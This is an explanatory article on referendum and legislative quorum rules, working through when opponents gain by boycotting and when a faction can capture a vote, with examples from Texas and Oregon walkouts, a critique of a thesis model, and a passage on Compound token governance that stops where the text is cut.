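# Quorum thresholds in voting: how large a faction must be to gain by manipulating turnout

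## What is a quorum, and how can turnout be manipulated?

A quorum is a minimum level of participation or support that a vote must reach before its result takes effect. Parliaments, companies and clubs set quorums for their meetings, and many countries set one for referendums, in which the whole electorate votes directly on a law or policy. Some online projects also set them for votes among holders of their digital tokens, where voting power depends on the number of tokens held. The usual aim is to stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone else. How well a quorum does this depends on what it counts, because voters who know the threshold can take it into account when deciding whether to vote.

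Even among nine voters, the quorum rule can change the result. *What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) charts every possible result for an electorate of this size. Suppose three people turn out and all vote for a proposed change. The change passes under simple majority rule. It fails if the rules also require at least four ballots, but passes if they instead require at least three yes votes. If a fourth person turns out and votes against the change, it passes under all three rules, because the no vote brings turnout up to four.

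| Yes–No | No quorum | At least 4 ballots | At least 3 yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | passes | fails | fails |
| 3–0 | passes | fails | passes |
| 3–1 | passes | passes | passes |

Under the four-ballot rule the fourth voter would have done better at home, an instance of what social choice theorists call the no-show paradox.

A *participation quorum* is a minimum number of votes cast, yes and no combined, and laws typically set it at half of the electorate. An *approval quorum* is a minimum number of yes votes, required in addition to the ordinary majority. According to Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues, it is commonly between 25% and 40% of the electorate, and sometimes higher when a constitution or sovereignty is at stake.

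### Notation and the default

Let Y be the share of the electorate that votes yes, N the share that votes no, and T the turnout, so that T = Y + N. Let q be the participation quorum and a the approval quorum. A faction, meaning a group of voters who share a preference and can coordinate whether they turn out, has size f. All of these are shares of everyone eligible to vote, so a proposal that wins 60% of the ballots on a 40% turnout has Y = 0.24. A change passes

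- with no quorum, if Y > N;
- with a participation quorum, if Y > N and T ≥ q;
- with an approval quorum, if Y > N and Y ≥ a.

Some laws require strictly more than the threshold, which can matter in a committee but hardly ever does in a national vote. The formulas above ignore blank and spoilt ballots, which matter slightly more. In Taiwan's referendum of 28 November 2026 on abandoning its nuclear-free policy, 7,434,677 people voted yes and 4,557,768 voted no, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). The threshold was 5,000,959 yes votes, a quarter of the electorate, so a = 0.25, Y was about 0.37 and N was about 0.23. Turnout was 62.79%, a little more than Y + N, because some ballots went to neither side.

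The *status quo* is whatever stands if the proposal fails or the vote is invalid. *Supporters* want the proposed change and *opponents* prefer the status quo. In Italy a referendum can repeal an existing law, so the supporters are the people who dislike the law, and the law survives if turnout falls short. In Slovenia voters can call a referendum on a law that parliament has just passed. The law falls only if a majority votes against it and those votes amount to at least a fifth of the electorate. This second condition is a *rejection quorum*. It is equivalent to an approval quorum of 20% on a proposal to strike down the law, with votes against the law counted as yes votes. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues use the same name for a much stronger rule, under which four opponents out of nine block a change even when the other five vote for it. In Slovenia a minority of those voting can never win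 in that way.

A missed quorum does not always preserve the status quo. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, the municipal code requires the winning side in a local referendum, whether yes or no, to have the votes of at least 20% of those eligible. Otherwise, the town council decides. If a town attached the same default to a participation quorum and the council favoured the proposal, opponents who stayed away would hand the decision to people who would approve it. Supporters who expected to lose the vote might instead gain from a low turnout. The British House of Commons has a different default. When fewer than 40 members take part in a vote, the House postpones the decision and moves on to its next business, so absence only delays the decision.

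### Boycott and capture

Where a missed quorum preserves the status quo, opponents can win by staying at home. This tactic, a *boycott*, works only against a participation quorum, because a no vote helps to make the result valid only under that kind of quorum. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe's member states on constitutional law, gives an example in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). In it, 48% of electors favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% intend to abstain. With a participation quorum of 50%, the proposal passes by nearly ten to one if the 5% vote (T = 0.53), but fails if they stay at home (T = 0.48). The Venice Commission adds that opponents who boycott the vote also drop out of the campaign, which is likely to depress turnout further.

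A boycott can reveal how the people who turn out are voting. *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, a theoretical study by Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, concludes that quorums can create situations that call the secrecy of the vote into question. In a village where opponents have agreed to stay at home, anyone who enters the polling station can be assumed to be voting yes.

Supporters can manipulate turnout by *capture*, in which a small faction turns out in force for its own proposal while most other people stay away. Without a quorum, a faction with f = 0.06 carries its proposal if only 4% of the electorate votes against it, whatever the remaining 90% think. A participation quorum of 50% would stop this capture, but the same quorum made the boycott above possible. In both cases the large group of people who do not vote decides the outcome, because their absence helps the opponents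 under the participation quorum and the better organised side without one.

It is often hard to tell from the result alone whether anyone manipulated turnout, because the official count doesn't distinguish an opponent who stayed home on purpose from a citizen who forgot the date.

### Why have a quorum at all?

Defenders of quorums give several reasons, which do not all support the same threshold. The most common is legitimacy: a decision that few people voted on has a weak claim to bind the rest. After the United Kingdom voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, a widely circulated petition for a second referendum demanded a participation quorum of 75%, above the actual turnout of 72%. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues caution that a fair comparison must account for how a quorum changes what voters and politicians do. If the 75% rule had been in place beforehand, people who wanted to remain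 would have had a reason to abstain.

Legitimacy is also ambiguous, as Maniquet and Morelli (2013) explain in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*. It may mean that enough citizens care about the question and have formed an opinion, or that enough citizens want the change, whatever the others think. Suppose the participation quorum is q = 0.5, the approval quorum is a = 0.25, and only 30% of the population has a preference, but 99% of those people want the reform. Nearly 30% of the population is then in favour, so the reform is legitimate in the second sense but not the first. The reverse cannot happen with these thresholds, because Y > N and T ≥ q together imply Y > q/2. Any proposal that wins a majority and meets the 50% participation quorum therefore has the support of more than 25% of the population. The participation quorum is the stricter of the two, and the extra proposals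 it blocks are, oddly, the ones with few votes against them.

Another reason for a quorum is the fear that an active minority will defeat a passive majority. Maniquet and Morelli note that the people behind a reform have had time to think about it and measure what they stand to gain. Others may be indifferent only because they are badly informed, or may stay away because voting is a nuisance. An example would be a small charge on every household that funds a large benefit for a few. The strength of this argument depends on what the absentees would have done. If most of them would have voted no, a quorum corrects the result. If they would have split much as the actual voters did, or if they really do not mind, it blocks a change that the absentees as a group did not oppose.

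Some defenders of quorums are concerned instead with minorities that a majority might override. They hold that a country should not alter its constitution, or the position of an ethnic or linguistic group, without broad consensus. The usual quorums do little to ensure this. A proposal that 46% of the electorate supports and 44% opposes clears any participation quorum up to 90% and any approval quorum up to 46%, though the electorate is almost evenly split. A qualified majority requirement (say, 60% of votes cast) would stop it. So would the blocking rule that Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues tested, if its threshold was below 44%.

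The Venice Commission generally advises against both participation and approval quorums. It objects that a high approval quorum can make change excessively difficult, and that a clear majority that falls short of the threshold will feel cheated of its victory. It also warns that officials may be tempted to falsify the turnout under either kind of quorum. It accepts an approval quorum for questions of fundamental constitutional significance. Its earlier survey, *Referendums in Europe* (2005), called an approval quorum "considerably preferable" to a participation quorum, because opponents facing a participation quorum appeal to people to abstain. These arguments are based on incentives and known cases, and don't establish how often the problems occur.

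### Pivotal voters and equilibrium

A faction that acts together can work out whether abstaining would help it, whereas a single voter has to guess what other people will do. A voter is *pivotal* if their choice to vote or abstain changes the outcome.

Suppose an electorate has two people, one who supports a proposal and one who opposes it. Each values their preferred outcome at 1 and the other outcome at 0, and going to the polling station reduces a voter's payoff by 0.1. A coin toss settles ties, including when nobody votes. Without a quorum, each does better by voting, whatever the other does. If the other person votes, voting turns certain defeat into an even chance, worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 instead of 0. If the other person stays at home, voting turns an even chance into certain victory, worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 instead of 0.5. So both vote. This is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither could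 gain by changing their own choice alone.

Now suppose a valid result requires two ballots. If the supporter votes, the opponent wins and gets 1 by staying at home, but by voting completes the quorum and gets a coin toss, worth 0.4. If the supporter stays at home, the opponent wins anyway and would only lose 0.1 by voting. The opponent therefore abstains, and so does the supporter, because a lone yes vote cannot pass anything. In this equilibrium nobody votes, even though the rule was meant to secure full turnout. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues describe a voter in the opponent's position as pivotal "in an undesirable way". They also allow for people who vote out of civic duty. If the supporter's sense of duty is worth more than 0.1, the supporter votes and the opponent stays at home, a pattern known as an *abstention equilibrium*.

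With an approval quorum of one yes vote, the result of the example changes and both voters turn out. The supporter must vote to have any chance of winning, and if the supporter votes, the opponent gets 0.4 by voting and 0 by staying home.

In an electorate of millions, unlike a two-person vote, any one voter is very unlikely to change the result. A model therefore needs something more, such as a sense of duty or a party that gets people to the polls, to explain why so many vote.

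### Rules now in force

Published tables of quorum rules go out of date quickly. Taiwan replaced its 50% turnout requirement with an approval quorum in a reform passed in 2017. Serbia dropped its quorum shortly before the constitutional referendum of 16 January 2022, and the *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework* for Serbian elections records that the result was valid at a turnout of 30.65%.

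The Italian rule comes from Article 75 of the constitution and a law of 1970, according to Articolotre's *Referendum abrogativo* (2026). It covers only referendums that repeal laws, and constitutional referendums have no quorum. Slovakia requires a turnout above 50%, according to Teraz.sk's *Štátna volebná komisia potvrdila neplatnosť referenda* (2026), and the referendum of July 2026 fell far short of it. For Slovenia, Reporter's *Referendum* (2026) puts the rejection quorum in the vote of 6 December 2026 at 340,000 votes. That is about a fifth of the electorate, the share the law requires. Primorske novice's *Volilna udeležba do 16. ure 35,53-odstotna, najnižja v volilnem okraju Piran* (2026) reports that 603,057 voters made up 35.53% of the electorate two months earlier, which implies a total of about 1.7 million. Switzerland, which votes more often than the other three, has no minimum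 turnout.

| Country | Kind of referendum | Quorum | If the threshold is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Repeal of an existing law | Participation, more than 50% | The law stays in force |
| Slovakia | National | Participation, more than 50% | The vote is invalid |
| Taiwan | National | Approval, 25% | The proposal fails |
| Slovenia | On a law newly passed by parliament | Rejection, 20% | The law takes effect |
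| Serbia | National | None | – |
| Switzerland | Federal | None | – |

Hungary could be the next country to change its quorum rule. Máté (2026) argues in *Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre* that under the present threshold, even the governing Tisza party's many supporters would not be enough to make a referendum on its planned constitution valid, and that the prime minister, Péter Magyar, might use legal manoeuvres to avoid such a defeat. The article appeared in *Magyar Nemzet*, a newspaper hostile to the government, so the motive it suggests for Magyar is a critic's guess.

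## How large must a faction be to gain by staying at home?

A boycott helps opponents who are too few to win the vote but whose ballots would bring turnout up to the quorum. To find the exact limits on the faction's size, we split the no side into the faction, whose members either all vote no or all stay at home, and a share N₀ of the electorate that votes no whatever the faction does. We assume for now that the faction knows Y and N₀ in advance.

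### The boycott range

Under a participation quorum q, a boycott changes the result in the faction's favour exactly when

- turnout misses the quorum without the faction: Y + N₀ < q;
- turnout reaches the quorum with the faction: Y + N₀ + f ≥ q;
- supporters outnumber the opponents even when the faction votes: Y > N₀ + f.

In that situation the change passes if the faction votes and fails if it stays at home. Solving for f gives

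q − Y − N₀ ≤ f < Y − N₀.

The range between the two limits exists only if q − Y − N₀ is smaller than Y − N₀, which simplifies to Y > q/2. Each additional "no" voter outside the faction lowers both limits by one, so the width of the range stays at 2Y − q.

Suppose the quorum is 50% of the electorate and that, without the faction, 30% will vote yes and 5% will vote no. If the faction stays at home, turnout is 35% and the change fails. If the faction votes no, the change passes only if the faction makes up at least 15% but less than 25% of the electorate. The faction therefore gains by staying at home only in that range.

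| Faction | Yes–No if it votes | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30–15 | 45% | invalid, the change fails |
| 15% | 30–20 | 50% | the change passes |
| 24% | 30–29 | 59% | the change passes |
| 25% | 30–30 | 60% | tie, the change fails |
| 30% | 30–35 | 65% | the change fails |

If the faction is below 15%, the vote is invalid even if all its members turn out, so staying at home doesn't change the result. From 25% upwards, the faction can defeat the change at the polls and doesn't need a boycott. The *critical faction size*, meaning the smallest faction that gains by a tactic, is 15% here. Oddly, a 20% faction that votes sincerely helps to pass the change it opposes, even though a 10% faction that does the same gets what it wants.

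Oregon's local property tax measures provide a check on the condition Y > q/2. From 1997 the state applied a 50% participation quorum to them. Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, cite a count by Foley of 1,117 such measures, of which 141 failed because of the quorum. Half of the 141 would have passed if just enough additional people had turned out to reach the quorum and all of them had voted no. These are the measures with Y above q/2, or 25% of the electorate, because the extra ballots would have brought the no side to q − Y. Opponents of these roughly 70 measures therefore did better by staying at home than by completing the quorum. The count doesn't show how many of them stayed at home for that reason.

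### How many opponents have to stay away?

So far the number of opponents has varied while everyone else's votes stayed fixed. A campaign that is considering a boycott usually faces a different problem. It knows roughly how many people are against the change, and wants to know how many of them it must keep at home. Let T be the turnout if everyone who means to vote does so. A boycott by f leaves T − f, which is below the quorum only if

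f > T − q.

The boycotters must outnumber the votes by which turnout would otherwise exceed the quorum. If the quorum is 50%, with 30% of the electorate for the change and 25% against, turnout is 55% and the surplus is 5 points, so only a little over a fifth of the opponents need to stay at home. The rest can vote no without bringing turnout back up to the quorum. A higher quorum shrinks the surplus and makes a boycott easier, though it also makes capture harder.

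In the Venice Commission's example, 48% of the electorate are in favour, 5% are against and 47% intend to abstain, so the surplus under a 50% quorum is 3 points. Just over three fifths of the opponents can therefore defeat the change by staying at home, even though nearly half the electorate supports it. An opposition of only 2% could also do this if everyone else who was not in favour abstained. The opponents' ballots would bring turnout to exactly 50% and the change would pass by 24 to 1, but it would fail if they stayed at home.

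So small a faction can succeed because 47% of the electorate would stay away anyway. Let A be the share that would stay away in any case. Since T = 1 − A, the condition f > T − q is the same as A + f > 1 − q. With a 50% quorum and A at 47%, the boycotters need to make up more than 3% of the electorate. If A were only 30%, they would need more than 20%. Herrera and Mattozzi call the tactic "quorum-busting" and likewise describe it as a way for defenders of the status quo to exploit apathetic citizens. *Referendums in Europe* records that opponents appeal for abstention even when they are very much in the minority. By this arithmetic, a small minority has the most reason to do so, because it would lose a valid vote.

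If every opponent stays away, turnout is Y, and the change takes effect only if Y ≥ q. A 50% participation quorum then requires half of the whole electorate to vote yes. A proposal with at least q yes votes is safe from any boycott, while one with fewer than q/2 cannot win a valid vote anyway. Between these levels, if a proposal would win a valid vote, the result depends on whether enough opponents stay at home. The 48% in the Venice Commission's example is at the upper end of this range.

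Opponents may need an agreement among several groups to keep enough voters at home. Suppose the quorum is 50%, 45% of the electorate favour a change, and two parties, each backed by 10%, oppose it. If both parties vote, turnout is 65%, so a boycott must involve more than 15% of the electorate to defeat the change. If only one party boycotts, turnout is 55% and the change passes by 45 to 10. A party therefore gains nothing from a boycott if it expects the other to vote, but should boycott if it expects the other to do so. Both parties voting and both boycotting are equilibria, but only the joint boycott defeats the change. Hizen (2014), in *A Referendum Experiment with Participation Quorums*, likewise finds several equilibria in a model of strategic abstention by a minority.

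### Boycotting when turnout is uncertain

A faction doesn't know Y and N₀ before the vote, but it can still compare the situations in which staying at home helps with those in which it hurts.

Staying at home saves the status quo if Y + N₀ < q ≤ Y + N₀ + f and Y > N₀ + f. This is the same boycott range as before, now treated as an event with probability P(saved).

The faction loses the status quo by staying at home if Y + N₀ ≥ q and N₀ < Y ≤ N₀ + f. In this case the vote is valid without the faction, and the faction's ballots would have defeated the change or produced a tie. P(lost) is the probability of this case.

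In every other case the result is the same either way. A faction that cares only about the result should therefore boycott only if P(saved) > P(lost). If its members find voting a nuisance, they have slightly more reason to stay at home. *The mathematics of the pivotal voter model with quorum requirements* makes the corresponding distinction for a single voter, who may be pivotal under a participation quorum either by reaching the quorum or, once it is met, by making or breaking a tie.

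Suppose the quorum is 50%, an opposed faction makes up 10% of the electorate, 30% of the electorate votes yes, and the turnout of other opponents is uncertain. If fewer than 10% of the electorate vote no outside the faction, the vote is invalid whatever the faction does. If between 10% and 20% do, a boycott works because it keeps turnout below 50%, whereas the faction's no votes would meet the quorum and let the proposal pass. From 20% up to 30%, the quorum is met without the faction, so a boycott lets through a proposal that the faction could have defeated by voting no.

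Suppose the faction gives these three cases probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The status quo then survives with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 if the faction votes and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 if it stays at home, so it should stay at home. If a late poll swaps the last two probabilities, the faction should vote instead.

The danger in this example comes entirely from opponents who ignore the boycott. The two conditions for a loss, Y ≥ q − N₀ and Y ≤ N₀ + f, can hold together only if f ≥ q − 2N₀. When the faction includes every opponent, N₀ is zero and the condition becomes f ≥ q. A united opposition smaller than the quorum therefore risks nothing by staying at home, even if it knows nothing about the other side's support, because any group of supporters it could have outvoted is too small to reach the quorum alone. A partial boycott is risky because the opponents who vote may complete the quorum and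 then lose without the votes of those who stayed at home.

This calculation assumes that an invalid vote is as good for opponents as a defeat of the change, which is doubtful. Portugal's referendum on legalising abortion failed for lack of a quorum in 1998 and again in February 2007, yet according to Herrera and Mattozzi parliament approved legalisation later in 2007. A clear majority against the change on a high turnout would have been harder to set aside. If an invalid vote is worth less to opponents than a valid no, they have a reason to turn out, but only when they expect to be in the majority. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães reach a similar conclusion using a different argument in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (2010). In their model, each voter weighs the likely effects of a ballot, and a participation quorum induces opponents who expect to be in the minority to abstain.

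### Walkouts in legislatures

Legislators are paid to attend and nearly all of them do, so the share who would stay away in any case is close to zero. The condition A + f > 1 − q then becomes f > 1 − q. Without a supply of indifferent absentees, the faction has to break the quorum by itself. It also has to be a minority, since a majority could simply vote the bill down. With full attendance the range is therefore

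1 − q < f < 1/2,

which is empty unless the quorum is above one half.

Most American state legislatures have a quorum of a bare majority. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* lists four that require two-thirds (Oregon, Texas, Indiana and Tennessee) and treats Massachusetts separately because of its unique rules. Everywhere else, the minority party cannot prevent a quorum if every member of the majority party shows up. But in a closely divided chamber where the majority party holds 53 of 100 seats and the quorum is 51, three absences from the majority let the minority prevent a quorum that day by staying away.

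The Texas House has 150 members and a quorum of 100, so at least 51 must stay away to stop business. On 3 August 2025 dozens of Democrats left the state to block a new map of congressional districts, which Republicans had designed to gain up to five seats in the US House. Attendance stayed around 95 over the next two weeks, according to Texas Tribune's *Texas House Democrats return to Capitol, ending walkout over redistricting plan* (2025). On 15 August it was 95 (Community Impact, 2025), so 55 members were absent, four more than necessary.

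Those four were a thin margin. Oppenheim (2025), in *Texas Democrats return to state, clearing way for new congressional maps*, reports that the roll call of 18 August showed 120 members present, 32 of them Democrats, and 30 absent, all of them Democrats. The party thus had 62 seats and needed 51 of its members, more than four in five, to hold out. In the Venice Commission's referendum, just over three in five would be enough. Once the others had returned, the 30 who still refused to attend were too few to prevent a quorum. One of them, Trey Martinez Fischer, said that he could not in good conscience join it.

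A walkout also has to last. Opponents in a referendum stay at home for one day, which settles the matter unless someone calls another vote. In Texas, the missing quorum stopped the House from acting temporarily. The legislature ended its special session early, on 15 August, because of the walkout, and Governor Greg Abbott at once called another with virtually the same agenda. The Democrats came back three days later, the House passed the map soon afterwards, and Abbott signed it on 29 August. The Democrats had gained two weeks and a good deal of publicity, which some of them counted as a victory. Where the majority can call another session, a large enough walkout delays a bill but defeats it only if a deadline passes in the meantime.

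### What penalties change

A Texas walkout needs 51 members whether or not absentees are fined, but fines affect how many are willing to take part. They can end a walkout by bringing back only its least committed members. In August 2025, 55 members were absent, so the return of any five would have restored the quorum. Each absentee also had some reason to return alone, because doing so would have spared that member further fines and still left the House without a quorum.

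House rules set the fine at $500 a day for an absence meant to impede the House, plus a share of the cost of trying to bring members back. In April 2026 a committee voted 6 to 5, along party lines, to charge most of the Democrats $8,354 each (Texas Tribune 2026). That is more than their annual salary of $7,200, and the rules forbid paying it from campaign funds. Some Republicans want higher fines in the 2027 session.

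Expulsion would be a heavier penalty, but under the Texas constitution it requires the consent of two-thirds of the House. A faction of more than a third, which is large enough to break the quorum, can therefore also block its own expulsion by voting together. Abbott tried to get round this by asking the Texas Supreme Court to remove Gene Wu, the Democratic leader in the House, from office. The court refused in May 2026. The majority in *In re Greg Abbott* wrote that the House's modest measures, which included withholding money from absent members, had "proved effective". That is hard to verify, because members also faced arrest warrants and the first session had already ended when they returned. In a concurring opinion, Sullivan urged the court to stand ready to remove members if they broke quorum again. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), no Texas lawmaker has ever lost a seat solely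 for breaking a quorum, but members planning another walkout would now have to allow for the possibility.

Under Measure 113, which Oregon voters passed in 2022, legislators with ten unexcused absences from floor sessions may not hold office for the next term. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Exclusion from Reelection for Legislative Absenteeism Initiative (2022)*, a chamber could punish absent members before the measure, but could expel them only by a supermajority.

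The first test came within months. The Oregon Senate has 30 members and a quorum of 20, so a walkout needs 11. Ballotpedia's *Three Oregon senators become ineligible for re-election under Measure 113* reports that the chamber had 17 Democrats, 12 Republicans and one independent in 2023, and that all but two Republicans were absent when the walkout began on 3 May. The Democrats and those two Republicans made 19, one short of a quorum. The independent, Brian Boquist, also stayed away, and reached ten unexcused absences on 15 May along with two Republicans. Any one of the 11 absentees could have ended the walkout by coming in, but it lasted six weeks, until the Republicans had won concessions on the Democrats' bills.

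The penalty may have failed to stop the 2023 walkout partly because its wording was unclear. The text barred absentees from the term "following the election after the member's current term is completed", which Republicans read as leaving them one more term. The Oregon Supreme Court rejected their reading in February 2024 and blocked eight senators from running again, according to OPB (2024), the state's public broadcaster.

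The penalty has a second weakness, which the ruling did not fix. A senator's tenth absence bars them from the next term, but later absences bring no further penalty. Tim Knopp, the Republican leader in the Senate, said the day before the ruling that if the court went against them, his members would "literally have no reason to show up". Senators who plan to retire lose nothing even at the tenth absence. A daily fine like the one in Texas is lighter, but it is the same on the twelfth day as on the first.

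The first absences also carry no penalty, which matters when a deadline is near. On 18 February 2026 all 12 Senate Republicans stayed out of the chamber, one more than they needed to deny a quorum, to try to stop a bill that would move a public vote on higher gas taxes from November to May. *Republicans are a no-show in Oregon Senate as contentious bill vote nears* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that senators could miss nine days before the penalty applied, and that the governor had to sign the bill by 25 February for the May vote to go ahead. Bruce Starr, the Republican leader, called the walkout a pause and declined to say whether it would run to the limit. The deadline was only a week away, so it would not have had to.

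## How large must a faction be to gain by turning out in force?

A boycott depends on withholding enough no votes, and capture depends on bringing in enough yes votes. Let f be the size of a faction that wants a change to pass, and let everyone else cast Y₀ yes votes and N₀ no votes, again as shares of the electorate. If the whole faction votes, the yes side has Y₀ + f and turnout is Y₀ + N₀ + f. The change therefore passes

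- with no quorum, if f > N₀ − Y₀;
- with a participation quorum, if f > N₀ − Y₀ and f ≥ q − Y₀ − N₀;
- with an approval quorum, if f > N₀ − Y₀ and f ≥ a − Y₀.

Suppose that, outside the faction, 3% of the electorate votes yes and 10% votes no. Without a quorum, the faction needs more than 7% of the electorate to pass the proposal. A participation quorum of 40% raises the critical size to 27%, because the vote is then 30% to 10% and turnout is exactly 40%. An approval quorum of 20% raises it to 17%, because the vote is then 20% to 10%. Unlike the boycott range, the capture range has no upper limit, although a faction of more than half the electorate is already a majority.

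### How no votes can help a capture

The critical size depends on how many opponents turn out, and under a participation quorum it changes in an unexpected direction. In the table, Y₀ stays at 3% and the no vote varies.

| No votes | No quorum | Participation quorum of 40% | Approval quorum of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | passes without the faction | 37% | 17% |
| 5% | more than 2% | 32% | 17% |
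| 10% | more than 7% | 27% | 17% |
| 20% | more than 17% | more than 17% | more than 17% |
| 25% | more than 22% | more than 22% | more than 22% |

Under the participation quorum, each no vote reduces the number of yes votes the faction needs by one, because both count towards turnout. This continues until the no side reaches 20%, half the quorum. Beyond that, the faction's difficulty is winning the majority, and further no votes make capture harder. Voting no hinders the faction as much as staying at home only once the opponents reach 40%. A smaller opposition that expects a capture can defend against it better by boycotting the vote, if it can rely on all its members to stay at home.

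The last two rows are the same under all three rules because every proposal that reaches a majority in them also meets both quorums. Under a participation quorum, a proposal needs more than q/2 in yes votes to win, so the 40% quorum guarantees barely more support than the 20% approval quorum. The faction needs more yes votes than this minimum when few opponents vote, because opponents' votes also count toward the participation quorum and they can choose to stay home.

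### Montenegro's model of gain and cost

These formulas give the size that a faction needs, but not whether anyone would find it worthwhile to assemble one. Montenegro (2026), in *Programmable Participatory Governance*, weighs the gain against the cost. The work is a thesis that proposes a digital system for public decisions, in which a proposal passes if turnout reaches a quorum Q and more than half of the votes are in favour. This is a participation quorum. A faction that controls a share f of the electorate gains

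G(f, Q) = g_max × (1 − e^(−k × max(f − Q, 0)))

and pays a mobilisation cost of

C(f) = c₁f² + c₂f.

The gain is zero until the faction is larger than the quorum. It then rises towards a maximum, g_max, at a rate set by k. The cost includes a squared term on the assumption that each further supporter is harder to mobilise than the last. Montenegro sets g_max = 0.80, k = 6, c₁ = 0.55 and c₂ = 0.08. With a quorum of 20%, a faction of 10% has a cost of 0.0135 and gains nothing, while a faction of 30% has a cost of 0.07 and gains 0.36.

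Montenegro's deterrence theorem holds that for any positive quorum Q there is a critical size f\* > 0 below which the cost always exceeds the gain. This is because the gain stays at zero until the faction's size reaches Q, while the cost rises from zero immediately. With Montenegro's parameters, f\* is about 0.209 for a quorum of 0.2, 0.318 for 0.3 and 0.431 for 0.4, or about one to three percentage points above the quorum. Doubling both cost coefficients raises f\* for a quorum of 0.2 only to 0.219. If the faction received the whole prize as soon as it passed the quorum, as it would in an ordinary vote, f\* would equal Q.

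The proof defines f\* incorrectly, but the mistake is easy to fix. Montenegro takes the supremum, or upper limit, of all the sizes at which the cost is at least as large as the gain. This works when g_max is 0.80, because the gain stays above the cost up to f = 1. But suppose g_max is 0.5 and Q is 0.2. The gain exceeds the cost from a faction size of about 0.215, but it levels off below 0.5 while the cost keeps growing, so the cost is larger again above about 0.875. The supremum is therefore 1, and the theorem would imply that no faction short of the whole electorate could profit. Yet a faction of half the electorate gains 0.42 at a cost of 0.18. The definition should instead use the infimum, or lower limit, of the positive sizes at which the gain is at least as large as the cost. This gives 0.215 in the example, and the theorem then holds for any positive parameters. If the gain is below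 the cost at every positive size, no faction profits.

### What the theorem leaves out

The repaired theorem follows almost entirely from the assumption that a faction gains nothing until it exceeds the quorum by itself. Under the rule that Montenegro specifies, other people's ballots also count towards turnout. In the example with 3% voting yes and 10% voting no, a faction of 27% wins a vote with a 40% quorum, well below the 43.1% that the model gives. Montenegro's simulations include a passive type of citizen who votes 14% of the time. If everyone outside the faction were of this type and voted no, a faction of just over 12% would win under a 20% quorum, where the model puts the critical size at 20.9%. Montenegro concedes that a faction need only outnumber the other people voting, and that the guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. The simplification overstates how large an attacker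 must be, so it is not conservative for a claim about safety, although Montenegro calls it that.

The model also omits boycotts. Opponents can win under this pass rule by staying at home, which takes no mobilisation effort beyond agreeing to do it. Montenegro's conclusion that higher quorums make coordinated manipulation harder therefore holds only for capture.

There is also a gap between the inequality and Montenegro's conclusion that coordination below f\* is not a Nash equilibrium. The inequality compares totals for the whole faction, but an equilibrium depends on whether one member would gain by leaving. The two tests agree for factions smaller than the quorum, because there is no prize and each member saves effort by staying at home. They can disagree above f\*. If a proposal would pay a subsidy to every farmer, each farmer does best to let the others vote, so a faction that would profit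 as a group may never form. Comparing totals is correct if a single person controls all the votes.

Montenegro also claims that a faction smaller than f\* can make a long-run gain by taking part in vote after vote if it is patient enough, meaning that its discount factor β, the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one, is above some β\*. Higher quorums are said to raise β\*. This does not follow from the model. Each round has the same payoffs as the single vote, so a faction below f\* loses some amount x every time, and its discounted total is −x/(1 − β). A higher β therefore makes the total loss larger. A faction of 15% facing a 20% quorum loses 0.024 a round, which adds up to 0.05 if β is 0.5 and to 0.24 if β is 0.9.

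The proof sketch refers to payoffs that arrive once the faction's "position is established", but nothing in the model carries over from one round to the next. The sketch also relies on the folk theorem, a result on how patient players can sustain many different outcomes in repeated games. That theorem covers only outcomes that give each player at least what the player could secure alone, and the faction can secure zero by doing nothing. The proposition could be saved only if an early success or a run of early losses made later votes easier to win. Montenegro's quorum varies with the stakes of a proposal, so a faction of 25% would lose under a 40% quorum and profit under a 20% one, but it would profit at once, without needing patience.

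### Guarding against both

Boycott and capture usually threaten different votes, so a fair comparison needs two examples. In a well-attended vote, 32% of the electorate supports a change and 23% opposes it. In a poorly attended one, 3% vote yes and 10% vote no before a faction joins the yes side.

| Participation quorum | Opponents who must stay at home to defeat the 32–23 majority | Faction that can capture the 3–10 vote | Smallest yes vote that can ever win |
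|---|---|---|---|
| None | a boycott is impossible | more than 7% | any |
| 20% | a boycott is impossible | more than 7% | just over 10% |
| 30% | a boycott is impossible | 17% | just over 15% |
| 40% | more than 15% | 27% | just over 20% |
| 50% | more than 5% | 37% | just over 25% |

With a quorum of 20% or 30%, the supporters in the well-attended vote reach the quorum by themselves, so their opponents cannot prevent a valid result. With a 40% quorum, about two-thirds of the opponents must stay away to invalidate the vote, and with a 50% quorum, fewer than a quarter must. A higher quorum also raises the yes vote needed for a capture. But a 20% quorum gives no protection in the poorly attended vote, because the no voters supply half of the required turnout and the faction must match them anyway to win.

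The conflict between the two aims is general. A participation quorum that protects proposals with 32% support from a boycott can be no higher than 32%, so a proposal with little more than 16% support may pass.

### Compound's Proposal 289

Capture is easiest to observe where the size and timing of every vote are recorded, as in many votes among token holders. Compound is a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on its rules and the use of its treasury, with one vote per token, and may delegate their votes. According to Compound's documentation, a proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour, so the threshold is an approval quorum. In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues put 1.1 million tokens at 11% of the supply, which makes the quorum about 4%. They write that the other large holders are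 mostly exchanges and investment funds that do not delegate their votes.

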